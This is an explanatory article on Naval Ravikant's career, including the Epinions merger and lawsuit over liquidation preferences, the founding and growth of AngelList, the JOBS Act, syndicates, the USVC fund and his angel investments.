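# Naval Ravikant's career: Epinions, AngelList, investing and writing

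## Dartmouth, Epinions and the lawsuit over the founders' shares

Naval Ravikant (born 1974) is an American entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded the consumer review site Epinions in 1999 and AngelList, a website where startups raise money, in 2010. His short pieces on wealth and happiness later became widely read. His interest in how startups raise money dates from 2003, when a merger made his Epinions shares worthless. Eighteen months later, the merged company was worth about $750 million on the stock market.

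Ravikant attended Stuyvesant High School in New York and Dartmouth College, where he majored in economics and computer science and graduated in 1995. The main account of these years is Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Avenging Angel*, a profile that relies largely on his own recollections. His first technology job was a work-study position at the same magazine, where he supported the computers and managed a database. He had thought of becoming a lawyer, and spent three months as an intern at the New York firm Davis Polk & Wardwell. The firm expected him to sit in a conference room in case somebody needed photocopies, and would not let him read a newspaper while he waited. It fired him after he began arriving late, wearing the wrong clothes and reading internet message boards.

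After graduating, Ravikant worked briefly at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, then moved to Silicon Valley and joined @Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines. He held stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, but only if they stayed for some years. He left in 1999, before he had earned about $4 million of them.

### The plan for Epinions

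Ravikant's co-founders were Nirav Tolia from Yahoo, Ramanathan Guha from Netscape, Dion Lim from Quote.com and Mike Speiser from McKinsey. He was chief executive when the company announced its first funding that July, according to InternetNews' *epinions.com Raises $8M for New Shopping Guide* (1999). The journalist Po Bronson followed the team for *Instant Company* (1999), a New York Times magazine article about how the founders built the company from nothing in twelve weeks.

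Online shopping guides of the time compared prices and specifications. Ravikant and Tolia thought that shoppers wanted advice from people like themselves, and they planned a site where anyone could review anything on sale. Reviewers would earn a few pennies each time another user read their review. Readers would rate how useful each review was, so that the most trusted ones rose to the top of each category. Epinions would sell nothing itself, but would earn a small commission when a review led a reader to click through and buy.

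Epinions relied on ratings instead of editors to judge its reviews. Nick Patience, a technology journalist, explained that the site posted reviews at once, with no check beyond a profanity filter, and let visitors group together the reviewers they had come to trust. A reviewer who criticized every product, or who praised products that most buyers had found faulty, would get fewer recommendations and lose readers, and therefore income. Analysts saw that the site needed thousands of good reviews to attract visitors, but that few people had much reason to write reviews without visitors to read them. Ken Cassar of the research firm Jupiter Communications liked the concept, according to *Epinions.com Aims to Change Online Shopping*, but wondered whether the company could get reliable reviews of so many products.

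The $8 million came from two venture capital firms, August Capital and Benchmark Capital. The founders' business plan was 16 sparse slides with no budget or financial projections. They set aside $5 million for gathering reviews without knowing what reviews would cost. Startups had usually raised a small seed round, built a trial version and then gone back to investors for more, but the Epinions founders wanted enough money to last until well after launch.

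The investors were backing the team more than the idea. Bill Gurley of Benchmark told the founders that one of the firm's partners had scored the idea at 6.5 out of 10 and the team at 9.5. When Tolia asked about a term sheet, the short document setting out an investment's main conditions, Gurley held out a hand and said Benchmark did handshakes instead.

By early 2001 Epinions had millions of repeat users, but it depended entirely on advertising and had shrunk from nearly 100 workers to fewer than 40, according to E-Commerce Times' *Epinions*. The company raised another round of venture money in a difficult market. By September it had added price comparison, and more than 250 merchants agreed to pay for referrals or sales, which brought the business back to something like the original plan. By December it had stopped losing money. Tolia was now chief executive, and the other four founders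 left before the 2003 merger.

### Who gets paid when a startup is sold

By 2003 investors had put $45 million into Epinions, and the terms attached to that money decided what the founders' shares were worth.

Founders and employees hold common stock, the ordinary shares of a company. Angel investors, who put their own money, usually a small sum, into a company at its start, generally hold common stock too. Venture capital firms usually hold preferred stock, which carries extra rights. The right that mattered at Epinions is the liquidation preference, the sum preferred shareholders receive from a sale before common shareholders receive anything. Most preferred stock in venture-backed startups can also be converted into common stock, so its holders can give up the preference whenever common stock would pay them more.

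In a simplified example, the investors have a preference of $45 million and would own 60% of the company if they converted. The 60% is invented, and real companies often have several classes of preferred stock with different terms. The investors take the larger of their fixed $45 million claim and their 60% share.

| Sale price | Fixed claim pays | 60% share pays | Investors take | Left for common holders |
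|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 million | $38 million | $22.8 million | $38 million | nothing |
| $60 million | $45 million | $36 million | $45 million | $15 million |
| $75 million | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million | $30 million |
| $150 million | $45 million | $90 million | $90 million | $60 million |

At a price below $45 million, the common holders get nothing. Between $45 million and $75 million, they get every dollar above $45 million. Above $75 million, the investors convert to common stock, and everyone shares the proceeds in proportion to their holdings.

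The two groups therefore have different reasons to sell. Fried and Ganor (2006), in *Agency Costs of Venture Capitalist Control in Startups*, describe a company with 50 common and 50 preferred shares and a preference of $100. The board can sell for a certain $110 or carry on, with an even chance of ending up with $300 or nothing. Carrying on is worth $150 on average, so it is better for the shareholders as a whole. But a sale pays the preferred holders $100 and the common holders $10, while carrying on is worth an average of $75 to each group, so preferred holders who control the board gain $25 by selling and the common holders lose $65.

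In principle, the common holders could give the preferred holders half of their common shares in return for not selling. The preferred holders could then expect $112.50 from carrying on, against $105 from selling, and the common holders would expect $37.50 instead of $10. Fried and Ganor doubt that such bargains are reliable, because a startup may have dozens of common holders, many of whom no longer work there and know much less about the business than the board does. They also grant that common holders in control may gamble with the investors' money, which is one reason venture firms want control of the board.

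The courts have given common holders limited help. In *Orban v. Field*, a 1997 Delaware case, preferred holders dominated the board of Office Mart and arranged a sale to the retailer Staples that paid the common holders nothing. Staples insisted that 90% of the common stock vote in favour, and the common holders refused. The board then gave the preferred holders company money to buy enough new common shares to outvote the rest. The court found no breach of duty. Fried and Ganor conclude that a board controlled by preferred holders may favour them, provided it can defend the decision as being in the corporation's best interests.

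### The merger with DealTime

DealTime, a price-comparison company, announced in March 2003 that it would buy Epinions and completed the merger in April. Tolia would become its chief operating officer, and Gurley and John Johnston of August Capital would join the board, according to InternetNews' *Wedding Bells for DealTime, Epinions*. DealTime renamed itself Shopping.com that autumn.

Shopping.com set out the basic terms of the deal, which are not in dispute, in its *Prospectus Filed Pursuant to Rule 424(b)(1)* (2004), the disclosure document for its IPO. DealTime paid in its own preferred shares and options, which it valued at $30.5 million. The preferred shares went to Epinions' preferred holders. The common holders received nothing for their stock, which ceased to exist, though some employees who moved to DealTime received options there. The California Department of Corporations held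 a hearing on whether the deal was fair, and substantial majorities of both preferred and common holders approved the deal.

The price was $30.5 million and a prior claim of $45 million had to be met first, so nothing could be left for the common stock. The dispute was over whether the price was right and what the common holders knew when they voted. The Alarm Clock's *VCs Deceived, Lawsuit Charges* (2005) summarised the founders' side from a report in The New York Times. The four founders who had left owned enough shares to block the merger. They said they agreed to it because they had been led to believe that the company was worth between $23 million and $38 million. They alleged that Gurley, Johnston and Tolia had withheld an agreement with Google that promised to raise profits roughly fifteen-fold, and said they would have refused the merger and waited for their shares to recover if they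 had known about it.

Epinions did sign a contract with Google. According to the prospectus, it guaranteed payments of $500,000 a month and supplied 9% of Shopping.com's revenue in 2003, or about $6 million, which was a lot for a company that had only recently stopped losing money. It is unclear from the record what anyone told the founders about the contract. When the companies announced the merger, Tolia told InternetNews that Epinions had been profitable throughout 2002, so its recovery was public. But the complaint was mainly about how much the Google money would add in 2003.

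Lawyers for a group of former common holders wrote to Shopping.com in May and June 2004. They claimed damages of more than $30 million and between 1.8 and 2.4 million Shopping.com shares, and they accused the controlling shareholders of agreeing to too low a valuation. A low valuation could benefit these investors because they were taking payment in shares. They kept a stake in the merged business, and as long as the valuation stayed below the preference, they did not have to share that stake with the common holders. The lawyers also challenged Tolia's account of his education and work history. Shopping.com's board investigated, and Tolia resigned on 30 June.

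Shopping.com went public in late October 2004 at $18 a share, which valued the company at about $500 million. By the close of the first day it was worth $750 million. Tolia's shares were worth $20 million, and the two venture firms made large gains on their initial investments of $4 million each, according to Millison (2004), in *Media Watch*. The other four founders got nothing. Ravikant told *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the day he realised this "was horrific", with people calling to congratulate him on the flotation.

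The preferred shares that DealTime issued for Epinions made up about 44% of Shopping.com's preferred stock in mid-2004. If they converted at the average rate, they were worth roughly $135 million at the offer price. All the preferred stock became ordinary shares when Shopping.com went public, so preferred holders no longer had priority, and common holders who had kept a stake would have shared in the gain. This does not prove that $30.5 million was too low in April 2003. The later value was that of the merged business, and Shopping.com noted in its prospectus that the stock market values of similar companies had risen significantly since January 2003.

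### Ravikant v. Tolia

Three of the five founders, together with former employees, filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 19 January 2005. According to VentureBeat, they accused August Capital and Benchmark of conspiring with Tolia to deprive them and other employees of nearly $40 million. They also named Shopping.com as a defendant, and alleged that Google had first planned to buy Epinions outright but dropped the idea when it found that Tolia had falsely claimed to have worked for McKinsey. Shopping.com said in a regulatory filing the same day that it believed the allegations were without merit and that it would defend itself vigorously.

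Accounts differ on how many founders sued. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine describes all four as arguing the case in one passage, but in another lists the plaintiffs as Ravikant, two co-founders and 39 former employees. Reports from early 2005 support the second version. Four founders lost their shares, and three of them sued.

Eric Goldman, who wrote *Ravikant v. Tolia*, was a former company lawyer for Epinions, and the merger had wiped out his own common stock. He was interested in the legal question of what preferred shareholders, and a board they control, owe common shareholders when a company is worth less than the liquidation preference. Other people were more interested in who was suing whom, because venture capitalists expect to do business together for decades and rarely take each other to court. Ravikant and Johnston had been colleagues at August Capital.

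Some observers sided with the investors. Techdirt's *VCs Eagerly Watching The Epinions Lawsuit* attributed the shares' worthlessness to liquidation preferences, and argued that founders who presented themselves as startup experts should have known the risk when they took the money. A reader who knew people on both sides commented that Yahoo had offered $700 million for Epinions around late 2000 and that management had held out for an IPO. This claim is unconfirmed. Mike Masnick of Techdirt later added that giving up the common stock may have been what made a deal possible, and that the Google contract looked more important in hindsight than it had at the time. VentureBeat's *Epinions settlement a black eye to VCs* quoted this view and replied that the contract might well have been very important to a struggling company.

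The sceptics have a point about the preference, and Ravikant has partly conceded it. He told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that he had not known what he was getting into when he signed term sheets at Epinions, which is why he later helped to start Venture Hacks, a blog of advice for founders. But the lawsuit did not depend on the founders' ignorance of term sheets, because a founder who understands a liquidation preference can still vote the wrong way if the figures are wrong. The common holders of Office Mart had refused their deal, and the board bypassed them. At Epinions, the common holders could have stopped the merger but voted to approve it, so the case rested on what they had been told.

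No court decided that question. The parties settled in December 2005 on undisclosed terms, and 51 former employees received a payment. Meland (2005), in *Venture Capitalists Settle Suit Over Stock Sale*, called it a federal case, but reports of the filing named a state court. Since it was not a class action, common holders who had not joined got nothing. Goldman, who was one of them, regretted this in *Epinions Settles Stockholder Lawsuit*, and also regretted that the settlement left the liability of venture capitalists who sit on boards as unclear as before. By then eBay had bought Shopping.com for $634 million. Epinions stopped taking new reviews in 2014 and closed in 2018.

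Fried and Ganor mention Epinions in a footnote, as an example of the harm that can come from suing a venture firm. Citing a February 2005 press report, they wrote that another firm, Dot Edu Ventures, had expelled Ravikant as a partner under pressure from its peers. VentureBeat had carried a similar story and withdrew it after speaking to both sides. Ravikant had never been a partner or employee at Dot Edu. He had helped there for a time, partly with raising a new fund, and was already deciding to leave when the suit began. Fried and Ganor's general argument is still reasonable, since a founder known for suing investors may struggle to raise money, and few former employees can afford a long case. But Ravikant is a weak example, because he raised venture capital for a new company, Omni-Explorer Technologies, in April 2005, three months after filing the suit.

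### Vast.com

Before turning to angel investing, Ravikant founded another company, Vast.com, which may have been the same business as Omni-Explorer. Laura Lorek, a technology reporter, dates Vast.com's start to 2005. It opened to software developers in March 2006 as a search service for classified ads, beginning with cars, jobs and personals.

Ravikant described the method in nav.al's *Something Vast This Way Comes*. A crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically, went through the web and used search forms to find listings it would miss by following ordinary links. Vast's software then identified which pages were classified advertisements and put their contents into a standard format. Other companies could use the results to build their own products. Sellers did not have to submit anything, a contrast that Ravikant stressed in VentureBeat's *Is there room for another classified site*.

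That also made Vast dependent on other people's websites. It searched 40,000 of them at launch, according to ClickZ's *Vast.com and Its Ilk Please Some, Annoy Others*, and Cars.com complained that Vast's crawlers were slowing its server. Techdirt's *That Didn't Take Long* (2006) pointed out that Craigslist had already blocked Oodle, a similar service, and could do the same to Vast.

Vast shifted towards supplying search tools that other companies could brand as their own. By December 2007 it served car and holiday-rental sites and was adding property, as Inman (2007) reported. John Price, who joined that year and later became chief executive, moved the company to Austin, Texas, in 2011 and focused it on cars and homes. Vast later raised $14 million for CarStory, its used-car listings business, according to Vator's *Vast raises $14M for used cars listings on CarStory*.

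## Venture Hacks and AngelList: opening up startup funding

Ravikant learned in detail from the Epinions lawsuit what a founder could lose through a term sheet. In 2007 he and Babak Nivi, another entrepreneur, started a blog called Venture Hacks to explain term sheets to other founders. Most founders negotiate investments only a few times in their lives, while venture capitalists do it for a living.

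One of the blog's best-known posts explained what Ravikant and Nivi called the "option pool shuffle". An option pool is a block of shares that a startup sets aside for people it will hire later. Suppose investors offer $2 million to a company that they value at $8 million, making it worth $10 million after the investment. In the term sheet, they also ask for an option pool of 20% and count it as part of the $8 million. The pool takes up $2 million of that value, which leaves $6 million for the founders' existing shares. The investors get 20% of the company with or without the pool, so the pool reduces only the founders' stake.

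Ravikant and Nivi advised founders to reply with a hiring plan listing the people the company would need to hire before its next round and the options each would expect. If the plan showed that a 10% pool was enough, the founders' shares would be worth $7 million instead of $6 million, without anyone renegotiating the headline price.

### From a mailing list to a marketplace

In 2010 Ravikant and Nivi began screening startups and recommending the best ones by email to a list of investors, initially 25. When they announced the list as AngelList, it had 50 angel investors who intended to invest a total of $80 million that year. The list was so popular that by the end of 2010 they had made it a full-time company, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine.

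AngelList became a website where startups and investors posted profiles and looked for each other. Tom Fallows, a former Epinions employee who invested through the site, told the magazine that founders previously had to talk their way into a meeting with each venture firm. He said this could take two months of full-time work and produce two or three offers.

At first the site only made introductions. From 2012, wealthy individuals could also invest through it, and startups paid nothing to raise money this way (Primack, 2014, *A disruptor shakes up angel investing*). AngelList screened the investors and supplied standard term sheets, which reduced legal fees. It also opened a recruiting service in 2012, and by 2014 it charged startups a fee when they hired someone through the site.

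Some early figures for AngelList count companies listed on the site as companies that raised money there. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported in 2014 that more than 100,000 companies had raised more than $200 million, or about $2,000 each. The same article said that 30 to 40 companies usually raised a total of $10 million to $20 million each month, or roughly $250,000 to $670,000 each. At that size, $200 million would have gone to between 300 and 800 companies, so the 100,000 was probably the number of startups with profiles. Ravikant distinguished the two in an interview for *Venture Capital, Disrupted* (Simonite, 2012), saying that the site had 20,000 startup profiles and that one or two companies raised money each day.

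### What the JOBS Act changed

US securities law limited how AngelList could offer online investing. A startup can avoid the expense of a public offering by selling its shares privately, mostly to accredited investors, whom the law allows to buy most private securities because of their income, wealth or expertise. In 2012 an individual qualified with an income above $200,000 a year or more than $1 million in assets apart from a home. Companies selling shares privately could not advertise the sale. Anyone who brought buyers and sellers together for pay also risked counting as a broker-dealer, a business that trades securities for customers or for itself and must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

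Ravikant went to Washington to ask for an exemption from the broker-dealer rules. He spoke to members of Congress and congressional staff, and organised a petition to Senate leaders with 5,000 signatures. The result was an exemption in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012, a set of measures to help young companies raise money. Under section 201, a website can host private share offerings, invest alongside its users and provide standard documents without registering as a broker-dealer. It must not take payment in connection with the purchase or sale of the shares, or hold customers' money or securities. People whom regulators have barred for past misconduct cannot use the exemption.

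The same section let companies advertise private offerings if every buyer was accredited and the company took reasonable steps to check this. The SEC put this change into effect in September 2013. Ravikant wrote to the agency that year to object to other rules it was considering, which he thought "could create disastrous unintended consequences for the startup community".

The ban on payment was awkward for AngelList, which planned to manage small investment funds and take a share of their profits, known as carried interest or carry. It asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if a business operates as it has described. The staff granted the letter on 28 March 2013, according to Whiteford's *SEC Issues No Action Relief to Accredited Crowdfunding Platforms*. The letter covered both the website, which admitted only accredited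 investors, and the AngelList company that would manage the funds.

In *SEC*, a note for business lawyers, Roderick (2013) explained the reasoning. A broker typically receives cash when a deal closes. AngelList and FundersClub, a similar site that received its own letter, would instead act as investment advisers and share in later profits, as fund managers commonly do. Roderick called the letters a ruling, but a no-action letter is only the staff's position on the facts in the request.

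Neither change let ordinary people invest through AngelList. A separate part of the JOBS Act allowed companies to raise limited sums from anyone, and the SEC's rules for it took effect in 2016. AngelList launched a spin-off called Republic that July to serve those investors.

### How a syndicate divides the money

AngelList announced syndicates in late 2013, which let a group of backers invest alongside a lead investor, deal by deal. The lead finds a startup, negotiates an investment and puts in some personal money, and the backers invest on the same terms. Early leads included Tim Ferriss, author of *The 4-Hour Workweek*, and Gil Penchina, a former eBay executive. Users also pledged money to Ravikant. Some leads could soon call on more than $1 million for a single deal.

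The lead could take up to 20% of the profit as carry, and AngelList took another 5%. If backers put $500,000 into a startup and their shares later sold for $1.5 million, the profit would be $1 million. A lead charging the full 20% would receive $200,000 and AngelList would receive $50,000. The backers would get back their $500,000 plus the remaining $750,000 of profit, for a total of 2.5 times their investment.

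Because each deal stands alone, a loss on one does not reduce the carry on another. Suppose the same backers put a further $500,000 into a second startup, which fails. A fund that charged carry on its combined results would treat them differently:

| | Carry on each deal | Carry on combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Backers invest | $1 million | $1 million |
| The two companies return | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
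| Combined profit | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Carry at 25% | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Profit left for backers | $250,000 | $375,000 |

A syndicate could still cost investors less than a traditional venture fund, which typically takes 20% of profits and also charges a management fee of about 2% a year. Syndicates did not charge that fee. On $1 million, it would total $200,000 over ten years, and investors would owe it even if every company failed.

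AngelList users put about $87 million into seed deals in the first year of syndicates, according to Primack. Monthly volume rose by more than 300% between February and October 2014 and reached a pace of $127 million a year.

Ravikant then sought larger investors. Institutions such as foundations often had to invest at least $10 million or $15 million at a time, so it made little sense for them to examine startups that wanted $20,000. Seed investing also tended to be profitable only when spread across dozens of companies. In 2014, a trial fund called Maiden Lane raised $25 million to invest up to $100,000 in each of a selection of syndicate deals. AngelList followed it with funds that would each back 100 startups, chosen by an algorithm with some human help. At the planned $40,000 per company, each fund would hold only $4 million, so a large institution would have had to invest in several.

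By October 2015 AngelList had raised $205 million for startups, only $43 million of it from institutions. That month it announced a $400 million fund with the Chinese private equity firm CSC, almost twice the total it had raised until then.

### Did AngelList weaken venture firms?

Kamal Ravikant, Naval's brother, told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that AngelList came from the idea of taking power away from venture capitalists. Naval told Primack that he was not trying to compete with traditional firms, though some of them thought he was. When venture firms offered to invest in AngelList, he said he would consider it if they introduced him to their limited partners, the institutions and wealthy families whose money they managed, and the talks ended.

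Syndicates gave individual investors more bargaining power. Ferriss told the magazine that he had $3 million to $4 million in automatic backing and had filled his last three deals in two to three hours each. He also advised AngelList on marketing, so he was not a neutral source, but founders value speed. Still, the average venture firm had $221 million to invest, more than twice what all the syndicates together invested in their first year.

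Small investors might also be getting the weaker deals. Founders with several offers will often prefer a firm that can help with hiring or invest more later, so the startups that turn to strangers online may be the ones that experienced investors have already declined. A good lead reduces this risk by bringing backers into deals they would not otherwise have heard about. But the lead's interests differ from the backers'. A lead who adds $10,000 to the backers' $500,000 can lose only $10,000, but if the investment triples in value, the lead earns $20,000 on that stake and $200,000 in carry. This gives leads a reason to do many deals, including doubtful ones, although a lead with a poor record will eventually struggle to find backers.

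Following a lead also replaced one gatekeeper with another. Backers promised money to people already famous in Silicon Valley, and those people decided which startups to show them. But there were more of these gatekeepers, and a backer could leave one after a single deal, whereas an investor in a venture fund usually commits money for about ten years.

Much of AngelList's business eventually came from serving venture capitalists. In April 2026, USVC, a fund managed by an AngelList company, reported that more than 4,500 active managers were running over 25,000 funds on the platform. Many of these managers would have found it hard to set up a fund on their own. AngelList therefore brought more people into venture capital, largely by making funds cheaper to run.

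### The company after Ravikant's time as chief executive

AngelList bought Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products, for about $20 million in late 2016. Ravikant wanted it to help startups find their first customers, just as AngelList already helped them find money and staff. AngelList spun off CoinList, a cryptocurrency business, in 2017 and its recruiting arm, as Wellfound, in 2022.

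Avlok Kohli became chief executive in 2019, and Ravikant is now chairman. Under Kohli, the company concentrated on software and administration for funds. In 2020 it introduced rolling funds, which let a manager raise money through quarterly subscriptions instead of all at once. A year later it added Stack, which handles incorporation, banking and share records for founders. Sacra's *AngelList Venture* lists Stack's price as a single $500 incorporation charge. Sacra also says AngelList sold roll-up vehicles, which combine a founder's many small investors into one shareholder, at a loss to attract founders who might later invest through the platform.

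In March 2022 AngelList raised $100 million in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global, at a valuation of $4 billion. It raised another $44 million from its customers the following month.

### USVC

For most of its history, AngelList's own investment products were open only to accredited investors. The USVC Venture Capital Access Fund (USVC) is open to any individual US investor with $500. It began operating in November 2025 and, according to USVC (2026), launched publicly on 22 April. Ravikant argued on X that "ordinary people can't invest until it's old" (Crowdfund Insider, *AngelList Launches USVC, a Regulated Venture Fund Available to Everyone*). Companies now stay private for longer, so more of their growth can happen before the public can buy shares.

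USVC can accept these investors because it is a registered investment company, with public disclosures, annual audits and a board whose members must be mostly independent. Its terms are in a prospectus dated 28 July 2026. Ravikant chairs the investment committee, and the portfolio manager is Ankur Nagpal, who founded the online teaching company Teachable and sold it for $250 million. AngelList Asset Management, the adviser that runs the fund, owned about a quarter of the fund's shares in June 2026.

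The adviser charges 1% of the fund's assets a year, but running costs and the fees of the funds that USVC invests in bring the estimated total to 4.55%. The adviser has agreed to cover part of this until at least 24 November 2027, which reduces the figure to 2.50%. It may later recover some of this money, within limits. On a $1,000 investment growing at 5% a year, the prospectus estimates total costs of $470 over ten years. That estimate includes a 3% sales charge, which people who buy through USVC's own website do not pay, and assumes that the adviser's agreement lapses.

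USVC advertises that it takes no carry, and US rules restrict such charges in funds for the general public. But the managers of the funds it invests in do take carry, generally 20% to 30% of profits. If USVC puts $100 into such a fund and the investment triples, a manager who charges 20% takes $40 of the $200 profit before USVC receives anything. USVC acknowledges this on its website and notes that there is no such charge on its direct investments in companies.

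At first, USVC held only a small share of its money directly in companies. Its *Schedule of Investments* shows net assets of $39.3 million on 30 June 2026. The only company it held directly was Mercury, which provides banking services to startups, at 12.7% of assets. Venture funds made up 28.7%, and vehicles that each invest in a single company another 22.2%. A further 39% was in a money market fund, probably because new money was arriving faster than Nagpal could invest it. Net assets had been only $9 million three months earlier. By 30 September the largest positions were the database company Supabase at 10.9%, Mercury at 10.7% and Ramp, which makes corporate expense software, at 6.8%. SpaceX was 4.3%. USVC also names Anthropic and OpenAI among its holdings, but neither is one of its nine largest.

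Investors cannot sell their shares on an exchange. USVC intends to offer to buy back shares worth up to 5% of its assets each quarter, but its board can reduce or cancel an offer, or pay less than the stated value. If requests exceed the limit, each investor can sell only part of what they asked to sell. USVC (2026) reported that requests in the first buyback, which closed that summer, were well under 5% and that it would meet them all. This was an easy test because the fund was young and growing and had plenty of cash.

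The fund's stated value rose by 11.8% between 2 January and 28 July 2026. The adviser estimates the value of private holdings itself, starting with the price the fund paid. On 30 June, 11 of the fund's 13 venture investments were still valued at cost, and one vehicle, NB Ventures XAI II, accounted for about 85% of the portfolio's gain. The early return is therefore weak evidence of how well the committee picks companies.

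After USVC was announced, Kohli answered some of the many questions about it on X and explained how the fees and carry work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AngleList CEO Provides Additional Information on New Venture Fund USVC*. USVC argues on its website that a typical fund investing in other venture funds adds a 1% fee and 10% carry to the 2% and 20% that those funds already charge. USVC aims to cost no more in total than a good venture fund. Whether it does will depend partly on its size, because many of its running costs do not grow with its assets. Its expenses in its first five months, before the adviser covered most of them, ran at an annual rate of 17.79%.

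The valuations also affect fees, because the adviser earns its 1% on a figure it estimates. AngelList has agreed to buy Carry, Nagpal's financial technology company, and some of his payment depends on how much USVC's assets increase. The prospectus discloses this arrangement, and auditors check the fund's accounts each year.

Other funds besides USVC sell ordinary investors stakes in private technology companies. Bloomberg's *Funds Pitching SpaceX Rush to Lure Retail Investors Before IPO* (2026) described a rush into listed funds of this kind, one of which had traded at about 30 times the value of its assets. USVC's investors avoid paying such a premium because they buy at the fund's stated value, but they cannot sell whenever they like.

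Through a programme called USVC Select, AngelList also lets accredited investors buy into individual startups without paying carry, an option closed to someone investing $500. To qualify, investors needed $100,000 in USVC or other funds under the same adviser, which USVC raised to $250,000 after June 2026. USVC acknowledges a conflict of interest in dividing opportunities between Select and the main fund. The old worry that small investors will be offered the weaker deals therefore applies within AngelList's own products, though USVC says the adviser's written policies address the conflict.

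## Investments, funds and later companies

Most startups that raise money from angel investors fail or pay back little, and a few return many times what they cost. Ravikant, who began investing in them around 2007, called it "an extremely hit driven business" in The Next Web's *Naval Ravikant* (2011). Suppose an angel writes 100 cheques of $25,000, or $2.5 million in all, with these results:

| Number of companies | Each cheque returns | Total returned |
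|---|---|---|
| 65 | nothing | nothing |
| 25 | $25,000 | $625,000 |
| 9 | $125,000 | $1,125,000 |
| 1 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| All 100 | | $4.25 million |

The angel gets back 1.7 times the money invested, a gain of about 5.5% a year over ten years. One company supplies nearly 60% of the total, and the other 99 investments together lose 29%.

If the angel had put only $5,000 into the best company, that investment would have returned $500,000 and the portfolio would have lost 9%. If the angel had needed 300 cheques instead of 100 to find that company, and the others had done no better than before, the overall gain would have been only 4%. In all three cases, the angel could name the same successful company. A list of famous holdings is therefore weak evidence of overall performance, because it leaves out the cheque sizes and the failures.

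Ravikant advised angel investors to back at least 12 to 24 startups. Even 24 may be too few, because if one startup in 100 is a big winner, an angel with 24 has only about a one in five chance of backing one. He also thought it "probably silly" for most people to put more than 5% of their wealth into startups, though he had invested a far larger share of his own.

### The Hit Forge

Ravikant's angel investments were usually between $10,000 and $50,000, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, and much of the money came from other people. Around 2007 he raised a fund called The Hit Forge from about 20 backers, including the Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper.

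Ravikant first planned to run The Hit Forge as an incubator, an organisation that helps people turn ideas into companies. Under the plan Malik described in *HitForge, a new twist on incubators*, small teams would each build a web product in a few weeks, with help from engineers abroad. The Hit Forge would turn a product into a company only if it attracted users, and would otherwise drop it at a cost of a few thousand dollars. People whose product failed would still share in the others' successes.

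That arrangement spread the risk, but it appealed least to founders who expected to succeed. Ravikant tried to recruit Drew Houston, who was starting the file-storage company Dropbox, but Houston declined. Ravikant gave up the incubator after meeting Evan Williams of Twitter. He had concluded that the best founders did not need him and he would do better to offer them money and some help.

The fund was almost fully invested by February 2011. StrictlyVC's *AngelList Deals Will Soon Be Private* (2016), which includes a November 2013 interview with Ravikant, puts its size at $20 million. That was enough for 400 investments of $50,000, more than all the angel investments he had made by 2019, so some of the fund's were probably much larger. He was a large investor in the software company SnapLogic, for example, and sat on its board.

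By 2013 he was making all his new investments through AngelList's syndicates. He said he had received offers to raise another fund, but preferred to follow his friends into deals and pay them carry, because it meant fewer meetings over coffee.

### Twitter, Uber and Notion

According to the Milken Institute's *Naval Ravikant*, his biography for a 2023 conference, Ravikant "seed invested in Twitter, Uber, and Notion". Speakers supply these biographies themselves. His investments in Twitter and Uber are well documented, though the amounts are not.

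Twitter's announcement of its first funding, *Taking a bite out of the Big Apple*, names Ravikant among its angel investors. MIT Technology Review dates that round to July 2007, when Twitter raised $5 million, so the online biography *Naval Ravikant* is wrong to date his investment to about 2010. The biography puts the amount at $25,000, which is plausible because Dartmouth Alumni Magazine lists Twitter among his cheques of $10,000 to $50,000, but he has not confirmed it. He told The Next Web that he invested much less than Twitter had offered to let him, partly because his advisers thought the price was too high. He expected to regret this for a long time.

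Ravikant had to persuade Williams to take his money. At a whiteboard, he explained the viral marketing methods he had been using on Facebook. Williams found them interesting but said Twitter would not use them. Ravikant later gave Williams full credit for that decision, because he thought faster growth would have spoiled the service.

Uber raised its first round in 2010, and Fortune's *The Uber effect* (2014) lists Ravikant and Nivi among the investors. CNN's *Uber's first investors open up about their wild ride* (2019) says the round raised $1.25 million, while Griffith's *Meet the Uber Rich* (2014) puts it at $1.5 million. Both give a valuation of $4 million, and neither says how much Ravikant invested.

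By June 2014 a new round was about to value Uber at $17 billion, 4,250 times its valuation when the first investors bought in. Their shares had risen only about 2,000-fold, because Uber had since issued new shares to later investors, which reduced everyone else's percentage. An initial investment of $20,000 was now worth about $40 million on paper.

Ravikant probably invested in Twitter and Uber through The Hit Forge. He told StrictlyVC that the fund had stakes in both companies, and AngelList's chief executive said the same in Kohli (2019), *Q&A with AngelList Co-Founder Naval Ravikant*. If so, most of the profit belonged to the fund's backers, and Ravikant earned only his carry and the return on any personal money in the fund. Reports often fail to distinguish direct investments from those made through a fund or another person. Griffith's list of Uber's angels originally included Nihal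 Mehta, who had confirmed investing, but Fortune removed his name after learning that the money had gone in through somebody else.

The date of Ravikant's investment in Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, is uncertain. The venture firm First Round says it invested the most in a $2 million seed round in 2013, and the online biography includes Ravikant in that round. But VC Cafe's *Notion the all in one workplace scratchpad* (2019), which relies on the data company PitchBook, lists him in an $18.7 million round in July 2019 that valued Notion at $800 million. PitchBook called this Notion's first documented round, so its list may include investors from earlier years.

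The return depends heavily on when the investor bought in. If Notion were worth $10 billion, someone who had invested at an $800 million valuation would have at most 12.5 times their money, while someone who had invested at $10 million would have up to 1,000 times.

Ravikant reportedly invested in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, but this is unconfirmed. Best of AI's *CEO of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition startup, has resigned*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, names him as an investor but gives no date or amount.

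### Judging the record

In September 2019 Ravikant told Kohli that he had made roughly 300 angel investments and that about 15 of the companies were unicorns, meaning investors valued them at $1 billion or more. That is about one in 20, probably a much higher rate than most seed investors achieve.

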